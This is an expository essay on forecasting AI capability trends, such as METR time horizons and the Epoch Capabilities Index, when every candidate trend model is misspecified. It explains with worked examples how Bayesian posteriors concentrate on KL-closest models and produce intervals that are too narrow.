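# Forecasting AI capability trajectories when every candidate model is misspecified

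## AI progress data, trend models and what it means for them to be wrong

Most forecasters of AI progress collect measurements of what past systems could do, fit a curve of capability against time, and extend it months or years into the future. Several curves usually fit the data about equally well, so a careful forecaster assigns a probability to each and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as new systems appear. The textbook argument for Bayes' rule assumes that one of the candidate models is true, but none of the candidates for AI progress is. Statisticians have studied since the 1960s what updating does when every candidate is wrong.

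### What forecasters extrapolate

The simplest record of AI progress is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a system solves. Scores can't exceed 100%, and systems tend to approach that ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Ethos 6 Challenges GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1*, a press-distribution article by Wang about a rival system, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in OpenAI's own comparison on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs. A straight line through such scores soon passes 100%. An S-shaped curve stays within that limit, but once systems solve nearly every problem, the scores can't measure further progress.

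METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids the ceiling by measuring in units of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length, timed on skilled humans, at which a curve fitted to the system's results gives it an even chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, which the system typically finishes several times faster than a person would. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,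 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters summarise their growth by a doubling time. A note for METR by one of the original horizon paper's main authors put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over three years, the horizon grows 64-fold if it doubles every six months and 512-fold if it doubles every four. If the doubling time shrinks, the growth is superexponential.

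The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per AI system. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind it. They suppose that system $m$ scores on benchmark $b$

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because benchmarks overlap in the systems they have tested, the fit can place a system from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 systems. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5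 at 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, against a previous high of 169, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not really capture what an AI system can do. A high ECI also does not show that a system can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The scores are also uncertain. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's move to a Bayesian estimate of the index. Under that estimate, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. So both horizons and ECI scores are already estimates from fitted models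 before anyone fits a trend to them.

### From a curve to a probability

A trend model is a curve of capability against time together with a probability distribution for the scatter around it. The simplest one for the ECI is a straight line with bell-shaped scatter:

$$y_i=a+b\,t_i+e_i,\qquad e_i\sim N(0,s^2),$$

where $y_i$ is the score of the $i$-th record-setting system, $t_i$ its release date, $b$ the gain per year and $s$ the typical distance from the line. The same equation serves for exponential growth in time horizons if $y_i$ is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon; $b$ is then the number of doublings per year.

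To judge whether a high score signals a change in the trend, a forecaster needs to know the scatter around the trend line as well as the line itself. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but add that this is one data point. If a new system scores four points above the line and the scatter $s$ is 2, the trend model gave a score at least that high a probability of about 2%, so the forecaster has reason to suspect a change. If $s$ is 4, the probability was about 16%, and the score is little evidence of one.

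Write $\theta$ for all the unknown parameters of a trend model (here $a$, $b$ and $s$) and $p(y;\theta)$ for the likelihood, the probability it gives to the whole record when the parameters equal $\theta$. Bayes' rule turns a prior, the distribution of belief before the data, into a posterior, the distribution after them:

$$\pi(\theta\mid y)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)}{\int \pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

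Parameter values that made the record more probable gain belief in proportion. The rule has the same form for rival curves $M_1,\dots,M_K$, say a straight line, an S-curve and a superexponential. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write it as

$$p(M_k\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_{j}p(y\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)},\qquad p(y\mid M_k)=\int p(y\mid\theta_k,M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k.$$

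The integral on the right, the marginal likelihood, averages a curve's fit over all the parameter values its prior allows, so a curve with one excellent setting and many poor ones can score lower than a curve that fits moderately well at every setting. Yao and colleagues show that this makes the weights sensitive to the prior. If a parameter's estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1, widening its bell-shaped prior from a width of 10 to 100 leaves the prior practically flat over that range but divides the model's posterior probability by about ten.

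To forecast, the forecaster averages over everything still uncertain. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(\tilde y\mid y)=\sum_k p(M_k\mid y)\,p(\tilde y\mid M_k,y),$$

where $\tilde y$ is a future observation and each curve's own forecast already averages over its parameters.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster asks whether the ECI record will rise by at least 20 points over the next year. The steady curve gives this a probability of 0.2 and the accelerating curve 0.7. Given the data so far, the forecaster assigns posterior probabilities of 0.75 to the steady curve and 0.25 to the accelerating one. The predictive probability is therefore 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.325.

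The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability (or density) it gave to what happened, and higher is better. If the rise happens, the steady curve scores −1.61, the accelerating curve −0.36 and the mixture −1.12, using natural logarithms. The two curves' scores differ by 1.25, which is the logarithm of 3.5. Bayes' rule shifts the odds between the curves by the same factor of 3.5, from 3 to 1 in favour of steady to about 0.86 to 1, which gives the steady curve a posterior probability of 0.46. Bayesian updating among rival curves therefore amounts to adding up their log scores as outcomes arrive. The log score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, so a curve can lose a lead built up over many outcomes by giving a very low probability to one that happens.

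### Misspecification

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as correctly specified if some parameter value $\theta^*$ exists for which the data are draws from $p(\cdot;\theta^*)$. The model is misspecified if the data come from a distribution $g$ that differs from $p(\cdot;\theta)$ for every $\theta$. A forecaster who expects 6 points a year when the truth is a steady 14 has a bad estimate but need not have a misspecified model, since the straight-line family includes a line with slope 14. A model with a perfect curve is still misspecified if no parameter value gives the right distribution of scatter around it.

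Trend models of AI progress fail the definition in four ways:

- The curve can have the wrong shape, since a straight line, an S-curve and a superexponential may all pass close to the past points while the real path follows none of them.
- The data points depend on one another, because many AI systems share developers and training methods and face the same test tasks, whereas the usual likelihood treats each departure from the curve as a fresh draw.
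- The pace changes, as when reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in September 2024 and the ECI frontier began to climb at 14 points a year, against 6 for systems without that feature, on Epoch AI's estimate.
- The measurements contain errors, including errors in the scale itself: Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds a horizon jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

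Any one of these makes a model misspecified, but how much it matters depends on the question. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

More data can correct a wrong prior, but they can make forecasts from a wrong model worse. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the average yearly gain is 6 points, with a standard deviation of 2, while actual gains average 14, with a standard deviation of 4. After four yearly observations averaging 14, the posterior estimate is 10, and after 36 it is 13.2. Now suppose the gains are growing, at 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 points in successive years, but the forecaster's model allows only a constant gain. Even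 without a prior lowering the estimate, it is 8 after two years, when the next gain is 14. After five years the estimate is 14 and the next gain is 26. The error has doubled from 6 points to 12 because no constant gain fits the trend.

Jewson calls a misspecified model more troublesome than a bad prior, because the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows, while the effect of a wrong model generally does not. An exception is a prior that gives a value zero probability, which no amount of data can raise. A misspecified list of curves can be seen as a case of this, because it gives the true curve zero probability from the start. A forecaster who has only a handful of record-setting systems also has too little data to outweigh a bad prior, so AI forecasts can easily suffer from both problems at once.

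### Whether the truth is on the list

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified model comparison problems by how the candidate models relate to the true model. In Yao and colleagues' wording, a problem is M-closed if the true model is among the candidates but the researcher doesn't know which one it is. It is M-complete if a true model exists outside the candidates and the researcher could write it down, but prefers the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain. It is M-open if the researcher knows the true model isn't among the candidates and can't write it down for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

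If a colleague generates an artificial ECI series from one of three published curves and keeps the choice secret, forecasting that series is an M-closed problem. The problem is M-complete if an engineer trusts a detailed simulation of an engine but forecasts its wear with a straight line because the simulation takes a week to run. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) remarks that statisticians do not entirely agree on the definitions of M-complete and M-open. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) offers a practical way to tell the two apart, which is to ask whether the analyst has formulated an acceptable model of what they actually believe.

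By that test, AI progress is M-open. A fully believable model would have to assign probabilities to future inventions, investment, what laboratories choose to train for and which tests their systems will face. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend. AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR investigated Anthropic and found that the benchmark index of the company's systems has grown at about 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

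I don't think the existence of detailed models of AI development, such as the AI Futures timelines model, makes the problem M-complete. According to METR's note, a single parameter in that model, governing how superexponential future horizon growth will be, can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there are few data on it. A forecaster can put a prior on that parameter and compute an answer, but I don't think that amounts to knowing the process.

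 The spread from 2028 to 2050 would then come mostly from the prior.

Economists are in much the same position. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls M-open the more realistic setting for their work and reports the main objection to using Bayes' rule there, a perceived logical tension between knowing that every listed model is false and giving each a prior probability. *Bayesian comparison of stochastic models of dispersion* (2022) argues that anyone who gives probabilities to the parameters of an imperfect model commits the same fallacy. It adds that the ratio of two marginal likelihoods is still meaningful when no listed model is true, because the logarithm of a marginal likelihood is itself a log score. In the invented example, the factor of 3.5 still measures how much better the accelerating curve forecast the outcome, even if both curves are false, but it becomes doubtful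 that 0.46 is the probability that progress really is steady.

Yao and colleagues consider averaging by posterior probability appropriate in the M-closed case. In the M-complete and M-open cases, it converges on the single listed model closest to the truth as data accumulate. Closeness here is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average loss in log score from using a model's distribution in place of the true one. Large-sample results like this require a true distribution that one can at least conceive of, even if nobody can write it down, so *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* assumes the M-complete case. That assumption may fail for AI progress, because a series whose pace changes when a laboratory invents something may have no fixed true distribution.

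## The closest-fitting model and why the posterior settles on it

Suppose for the moment that the measurements do come from a fixed distribution $g$, which the forecaster doesn't know, and that each one is an independent draw from it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a model $p$ from $g$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)=E_g\!\left[\log\frac{g(y)}{p(y)}\right]=E_g[\log g(y)]-E_g[\log p(y)],$$

where $E_g$ is the average over outcomes in the proportions in which $g$ produces them. The first term on the right is the average log score of someone who knows the truth, and the second is the average log score of the model. The divergence is zero if the model equals $g$ and positive otherwise. As *Model Selection* (2019), a set of statistics notes, points out, the first term doesn't depend on the model. So the closest model is simply the one with the highest average log score, and a forecaster can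 estimate which of two models is closer without knowing $g$.

### How the odds between two wrong models grow

Take two wrong models, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with their parameters fixed. After $n$ independent observations, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(p_1\mid y)}{P(p_2\mid y)}=\log\frac{P(p_1)}{P(p_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_1(y_i)}{p_2(y_i)}.$$

Each term in the sum is the difference between the two models' log scores on one outcome. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under $g$. Adding and subtracting $\log g(y)$ inside that expectation gives

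$$E_g\!\left[\log\frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)}\right]=E_g\!\left[\log\frac{g(y)}{p_2(y)}\right]-E_g\!\left[\log\frac{g(y)}{p_1(y)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_2)-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_1).$$

The log odds are therefore roughly the prior log odds plus $n$ times this difference. The prior term stays fixed while the second term grows with every observation, so the odds in favour of the closer model grow exponentially, even if neither model is true.

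In a hypothetical example, the ECI record has a 0.5 probability of rising each month, independently of other months. One model puts this probability at 0.6 and another at 0.3. Their divergences from the truth are 0.020 and 0.087, so the log odds move towards the 0.6 model by 0.067 a month on average. If the record rises in exactly half of the months, equal prior odds become 3.8 to 1 after 20 months and 794 to 1 after 100. The forecaster is then 99.9% sure of the 0.6 model, although the true probability is 0.5.

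The worse model can stay ahead by luck for a long time, because chance fluctuations in the sum grow with $\sqrt n$ while the drift grows with $n$. In this example, the worse model is still ahead after 20 months in about one case in four, after 100 months in about one in seven, and after 1,000 months in fewer than one in 2,000. A forecaster with data on a few dozen record-setting systems can't assume the leading model is the closest one, unless the candidates differ a lot.

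The same reasoning extends to a model with unknown parameters, since each value of $\theta$ can count as a separate candidate. But a continuous parameter gives infinitely many candidates, and at any given moment some of them may fit well by luck. Ruling this out requires extra conditions, and finding them is much of the work in proving the theorems.

### What the theorems prove

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, describes this set as the models allowed by the prior that best approximate the truth in KL divergence. He adds that Berk assumed independent, identically distributed data and placed rather strong restrictions on the likelihoods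 and the parameter space.

The carrier can contain more than one model, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down among them. This can happen when two models are tied. If the ECI record rises in half of all months and the two candidates assign a rise probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, both are equally close to the truth, so the log odds between them have no drift. Each month moves the log odds up or down by 0.41. After 100 months they are typically about 4 away from zero, which means odds of more than 50 to 1 for one model or the other, by chance. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does shrink to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right.

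White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied the parameter value that makes the data most probable, an estimate that uses no prior. He showed that under regularity conditions this estimate converges to a well-defined limit even if the model is wrong, and he emphasised that the limit is the KL-closest value. Lecture notes from Stanford state a version of the theorem for independent draws from one distribution, with the added condition that there is a unique closest value. White credits Berk and the statistician Peter Huber with first considering the question, independently of each other. He also warns that the limit may or may not be the quantity a researcher wants. A forecaster who wants to know the current pace of AI progress may therefore get a very precise estimate of a different quantity.

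Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to families too rich for a finite list of parameters, such as all smooth curves. Their data are also independent draws from one distribution, and they impose two main conditions:

- The prior must give enough probability to models near the closest one.
- The family must not be too complex, which they measure by how many sets of a certain kind it takes to cover the models at a given distance from the closest one.

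Under these conditions, the posterior probability outside a shrinking neighbourhood of the closest model goes to zero. For ordinary models with a few parameters, the neighbourhood can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The posterior can narrow even faster if the closest value lies at the edge of what the prior allows. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the data are normal with mean 0, but the model requires a mean of at least 1. The posterior then concentrates at 1 at the rate $1/n$. A forecaster who rules out doubling times below six months when the true doubling time is four months could likewise become sure of six months unusually fast.

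The first condition isn't enough by itself. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples in which the prior puts probability near the closest model in KL divergence, but the posterior still fails to concentrate there. They also take what they call a preliminary step towards handling data that are independent but come from different distributions. Capability scores are at best of that kind, since a score's distribution depends on the system's release date.

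Shalizi drops independence altogether. He replaces the divergence for a single observation with a divergence rate, the average loss in log score per unit of time over a long record:

$$h(\theta)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,E\!\left[\log\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t)}\right],$$

where $p$ is the true density of the whole record and $f_\theta$ the density under model $\theta$. His main assumption about the data is that the realised loss per unit of time settles down to $h(\theta)$ for each model. Given that and some conditions on the prior, the posterior density at $\theta$ shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between $h(\theta)$ and the smallest divergence rate available. Further conditions ensure that any set of models whose rates all exceed the smallest by some margin loses all its probability.

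One of Shalizi's examples is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Each candidate model predicts the next digit from a fixed number of earlier digits, called its memory. All the candidates are wrong, because a block can be longer than any fixed memory, but models with longer memories come closer to the true process, and the gap can be made as small as desired. The posterior therefore keeps shifting toward models with longer memories and never reaches the true process.

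The conditions on the prior mainly restrict very flexible models. A model that predicts the record so far will repeat exactly, forever, fits that record perfectly. If the prior gives this model enough weight, it will dominate the posterior, even though the next observation will probably refute it. Shalizi notes that his techniques can't guarantee convergence through conditions on the prior alone, because how much flexibility is too much depends on the process that produces the data.

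He also proves a bound on forecasting error. In the long run, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure based on the square roots of the two densities) between the predictive distribution and the true distribution of the next observation is at most the smallest divergence rate among the candidates. This guarantees accurate forecasts if some candidate is nearly right, but the bound is too loose to be useful if they are all far off. It also assumes that average losses converge, which a few years of data on AI progress can't establish.

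### The closest-fitting trend line

For the straight-line model with normal scatter, the log density of a score $y$ at date $t$ is

$$\log p(y\mid t)=-\log\!\big(s\sqrt{2\pi}\big)-\frac{(y-a-b\,t)^2}{2s^2}.$$

Whatever the value of $s$, the line with the highest average log score is the one with the smallest average squared distance from the data. If the true score is a curve $f_0(t)$ plus scatter with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, that average splits into two parts:

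$$E\big[(y-a-b\,t)^2\big]=\sigma^2+E_t\big[(f_0(t)-a-b\,t)^2\big],$$

where $E_t$ averages over dates in the proportions in which they occur in the data. Only the second part depends on the line. The closest-fitting line is therefore the least-squares line through the true curve at the sampled dates, as Kleijn and van der Vaart show for regression in general. The closest-fitting $s^2$ equals the whole right-hand side, so the line's misfit ends up counted as extra scatter.

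Kleijn and van der Vaart conclude from this that a forecaster who wrongly assumes normal scatter will still find the true curve, provided that the family contains it, the real scatter averages zero, and extreme values are rare enough. Getting the shape of the curve wrong is more serious, because the answer then depends on the mix of dates in the data. Each period is weighted by the number of systems it supplies, so future dates get no weight.

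### A seven-year example

Suppose that capability doubles every 7 months for five years and then every 4 months for two. Measure it in doublings since the start, so that exponential growth is a straight line, and let $t$ be the time in months. The true curve is

$$f_0(t)=\frac t7+\frac{3}{28}\max(0,\,t-60),$$

because $\tfrac14-\tfrac17=\tfrac3{28}$. For systems spread evenly over the 84 months, the variance of the dates is $84^2/12=588$. The covariance between $t$ and $\max(0,t-60)$ is about 116.6. The least-squares slope is therefore

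$$b=\frac17+\frac3{28}\times\frac{116.6}{588}\approx0.1641\ \text{doublings a month},$$

which is a doubling time of about 6.1 months. The line passes through the average date, 42 months, and the average level, 6.37 doublings, and this fixes the rest of it:

| Months since start | True level (doublings) | Closest line (doublings) | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.52 | 1.4 times too low |
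| 60 | 8.57 | 9.32 | 1.7 times too high |
| 84 (end of record) | 14.57 | 13.26 | 2.5 times too low |
| 108, if the 4-month pace continues | 20.57 | 17.20 | 10 times too low |

The slope is a weighted average of the two paces, with about 80% of the weight on the old one and 20% on the new one. The new pace covers the last two years, which are 29% of the record, but it gets less weight than that because a least-squares slope depends most on the pace in the middle of the record. The slope depends hardly at all on the pace at the start or the end, although forecasters usually care most about the pace at the end.

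More systems from the same seven years would not help. If the true scatter is half a doubling, 20 systems give a 95% interval for the doubling time of roughly 5.7 to 6.6 months, and 500 systems narrow it to between 6.0 and 6.2. Neither interval contains 7 or 4 months, the only doubling times in the history.

The closest line's doubling time depends on the mix of dates in the data, even when the history stays the same. It is 5.9 months if half the systems come from the last two years, and 5.4 months if nine in ten do. Records of AI progress may well lean towards recent years, because evaluators now have more systems to test and more tests to give them.

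Forecasters get more data mostly by waiting, which makes the record longer as well as denser. After two more years at the 4-month pace, the closest line through all nine years has a doubling time of 5.3 months. Its slope is closer to the current pace than before, but the line is now too low by a factor of 3 at the end of the record, up from 2.5 two years earlier. If the 4-month pace lasted for decades, the line's doubling time would eventually approach 4 months.

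In a rival model, capability has always doubled every 4 months and stands at its true level today. This model is badly wrong about the first five years but, if the pace holds, exactly right about the next two. With each model's scatter set to its closest-fitting value, the rival's log score is about 1.5 lower per system than the original model's. After 20 evenly spread systems, equal prior odds typically become more than ten trillion to one against the rival. The posterior correctly favors the model that fits the past data better, even when the rival would give the forecaster better predictions.

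KL divergence measures how well a model predicts new observations only when they come from the distribution that produced the old ones. If someone found test results from forgotten systems spread evenly over the seven years, the 6.1-month line would on average get a better log score on those results than any other straight line with the same scatter. Year nine is outside that distribution, so the line's close fit to the record supports a forecast for that year only on the assumption that the old pattern continues. A forecaster has to defend that assumption with evidence about what drives progress, because the 6.1-month line fits the record better than the rival model but is wrong about year nine.

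### Rare events and other measures of distance

KL divergence is very sensitive to rare outcomes because the log score has no lower limit. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2025) gives an extreme case with two models of a rare event. One gives the event a probability of zero, and the other a probability of one half. If the true probability is one in 1,000 a month, the first model is off by only 0.001, but its divergence is infinite because the event can happen. The second is off by 0.499 but has a divergence of 0.69, so it is the closest-fitting model.

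The data would instead favour the "never" model for a long time. After 20 months without the event, equal prior odds become more than a million to one in its favour. The first time the event happens, the model's probability drops to zero and stays there.

In their second case, nearly all the data come from a normal distribution centred on 0, but a tiny fraction lie extremely far away. If the model assumes normal scatter around an unknown centre, the KL-closest centre is the overall mean. If one value in 1,000 lies around 10,000, that mean is about 10, where there are practically no data. About nine in ten samples of 100 contain no such value, so they provide no evidence that the KL-closest centre differs from 0. The centre closest in Hellinger distance stays near 0 as the outlying fraction shrinks, and Park and colleagues consider it the better target.

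Two measures of distance can also rank ordinary trend models differently. Suppose that 99 in 100 systems score close to a known ECI curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that one in 100 lands about 20 points above it. Models A and B both assume normally distributed scatter around the curve, with standard deviations of 1 point and 3 points respectively. Their average log scores are −3.42 and −2.30, so B is closer in KL divergence. But A is closer in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. That distance is 0.01 for A and about 0.49 for B, because B spreads its probability much too widely for the 99 in 100 systems near the curve.

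The posterior would first favour A, with each ordinary system adding about 0.65 to the log odds in its favour. A single 20-point jump moves the log odds by about 177 towards B, enough to cancel the evidence from about 270 ordinary systems. Jewson points out more generally that removing one outlier, or slightly changing the model's tails, can lead to very different conclusions.

The usual measures of distance all recover the true parameter value if the model is correct. Jewson notes that they can lead to different values when the model is wrong, so the forecaster has to decide which kind of error matters. A measure that largely ignores the 20-point jump, such as total variation, is preferable if the jump came from a faulty benchmark. But if the jump was a real breakthrough of a kind that may recur, the log score is preferable because it penalizes a model that treats the jump as practically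 impossible. A forecast fitted with total variation would then leave out the outcome that a planner most needs to know about.

A forecaster can also keep the log score but assume a different distribution for the scatter around the curve. Kleijn and van der Vaart analyse the Laplace distribution, whose log density falls in proportion to the distance from the curve, rather than the squared distance as in the normal distribution. The closest-fitting curve then follows the median of the scatter instead of the mean, and their result no longer needs extreme values to be rare. A few extreme scores would hardly move the trend. This would help very little in the seven-year example, because the recent systems are not outliers and a straight line would still average over two different paces.

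## Why beliefs become too certain when every model is wrong

A forecaster who accepts the closest-fitting line as a summary of the past still needs to know how precisely the data determine it. The posterior measures this precision well in large samples if the model is right, but it can be several times too narrow if the model is wrong. It can also put nearly all its probability on one of several equally bad models, and in some cases it never concentrates on the best model.

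### Intervals of the wrong width

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Its coverage is how often the interval would contain its target if the forecaster could rerun history many times and compute a new interval each time. For a correct, smooth model with a few parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that coverage approaches 95% as data accumulate.

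Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens when the model is wrong. Write $\theta^\dagger$ for the closest-fitting parameter value and define

$$V=-E_g\!\left[\frac{\partial^2\log p(y;\theta^\dagger)}{\partial\theta^2}\right],\qquad \Lambda=E_g\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y;\theta^\dagger)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

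$V$ measures how sharply the average log score falls as $\theta$ moves away from its best value. $\Lambda$ measures how much the pull on $\theta$ varies from one observation to the next. For $n$ independent observations, the posterior is approximately normal and centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance $V^{-1}/n$. But over repeated datasets, the estimate itself varies around $\theta^\dagger$ with covariance

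$$\frac1n\,V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because $\Lambda$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. The two covariances agree if the model is correct, since then $\Lambda=V$. Otherwise they generally differ, and the credible interval has the right centre but the wrong width. More data don't correct the width, because both covariances shrink in proportion to $1/n$ and their ratio stays the same.

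Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes normal scatter with a standard deviation of 1 and estimates only the mean. Then $V=1$, while $\Lambda$ equals the true variance. If the true standard deviation is 2, the 95% interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only 67% of the time. If the true standard deviation is one half, the interval is twice as wide as necessary and its coverage is 99.99%. Wu and Martin (2020) emphasise in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level.

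Forecasters of AI progress usually avoid this mistake by estimating the scatter along with the trend, but they usually still assume that the scatter is the same throughout the record. Suppose that systems are spread evenly over the record, and that the scatter is three times as large in the first and last quarters as in the middle half. The systems at the ends have the most influence on the slope, so the slope's interval should be about 26% wider than the one the model gives, which contains the true slope 88% of the time. If the noisy systems were in the middle half instead, the model's interval would be about 1.6 times too wide. A forecaster therefore can't correct for a wrong model by always widening intervals by the same amount.

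A posterior with the wrong width also leads to worse decisions. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, compared the ordinary posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate with the sandwich covariance. He showed that in large samples, decisions about the closest-fitting parameter value generally have a lower average loss when they are based on the artificial posterior.

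Suppose a planner has to prepare for the level of the ECI trend at some date, and the loss from each point of under-preparation is nine times the loss from each point of over-preparation. The best choice is the 90th percentile of the planner's uncertainty about the level. If the posterior has a standard deviation of 1 point but the estimate actually varies with a standard deviation of 3, the planner prepares for 1.3 points above the estimate when 3.8 would be best. The level then exceeds the preparations 33% of the time instead of 10%, and the average loss is about 50% higher than with the best choice. The posterior's width would not matter to a planner who only wanted a best guess under squared-error loss, because that guess is the posterior's centre, which is the same at either width.

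Even with Müller's correction, the closest-fitting value may not be the quantity of interest. White warned of this problem, and *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) also points it out. In the seven-year example, a corrected interval would still centre on a doubling time of 6.1 months.

### Releases that share their errors

Dependence between AI releases probably distorts uncertainty intervals more than uneven scatter does. Many systems share developers and training methods, so five consecutive releases above the trend line may reflect a single advance, but the usual likelihood treats them as five independent pieces of evidence.

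Suppose that the errors of neighbouring releases have a correlation of $\rho=0.8$, and that the correlation falls to $0.8^2=0.64$ for releases two apart, $0.8^3$ for releases three apart, and so on. In a long record, the variance of an average is then larger than under independence by the factor

$$1+2\rho+2\rho^2+2\rho^3+\cdots=\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}=9.$$

By this measure, 27 releases carry about as much information as 3 independent ones. Because an interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, intervals calculated as if the releases were independent are about three times too narrow.

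The factor of nine is slightly too large for a record of only 27 releases, but a second effect nearly makes up the difference. If the releases are equally spaced, the correlation makes the slope of a fitted straight line 2.2 times as variable as the independent model implies. It also makes the scatter look smaller than it is, because the line follows some of the shared swings. Together, the two effects make the slope's interval about 2.9 times too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true slope only about half the time.

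More releases over the same years would add almost no information. If the correlation depends on the time between releases, doubling their number to 54 puts neighbouring releases closer together and raises their correlation from 0.8 to about 0.89. The 54 releases still carry as much information as about 3 independent ones, but the model treats all 54 as independent, so its intervals are 4.2 times too narrow. A forecaster who adds every minor release to the dataset may become more confident without learning much about the trend.

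The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. If it were 0.5, the 27 releases would carry as much information as about 9 independent ones, and intervals would be 1.7 times too narrow. A forecaster can estimate the correlation from the deviations around the fitted line, but in a short record the estimate tends to be too low, because fitting the line removes part of the shared movement. The sandwich formula doesn't solve this problem, because with dependent data $\Lambda$ has to include the covariances between observations, and one short record provides little information about them.

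### Certainty about one of two equally wrong models

Even if the observations are independent, Bayes' rule can become far too certain about which model is right. A fair coin judged by models that give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 is the same kind of tie as the one between the two ECI models in the previous section. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by $0.6/0.4=1.5$ and each tail divides them by 1.5, so with equal prior odds

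$$\log\frac{P(0.6\mid y)}{P(0.4\mid y)}=(\text{heads}-\text{tails})\times\ln 1.5.$$

The typical gap between heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so the odds become more extreme as data accumulate.

| Tosses | Odds above 10 to 1 for either model | Odds above 99 to 1 for either model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% of datasets | 1% |
| 100 | 62% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 73% |
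| 10,000 | 96% | 91% |

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) uses this coin to introduce its study of Bayesian model selection. The paper points out that in a long series of flips, both models' probabilities are between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within five of an even split, which leaves 11 possible counts. A count that close to even becomes rare as the series grows.

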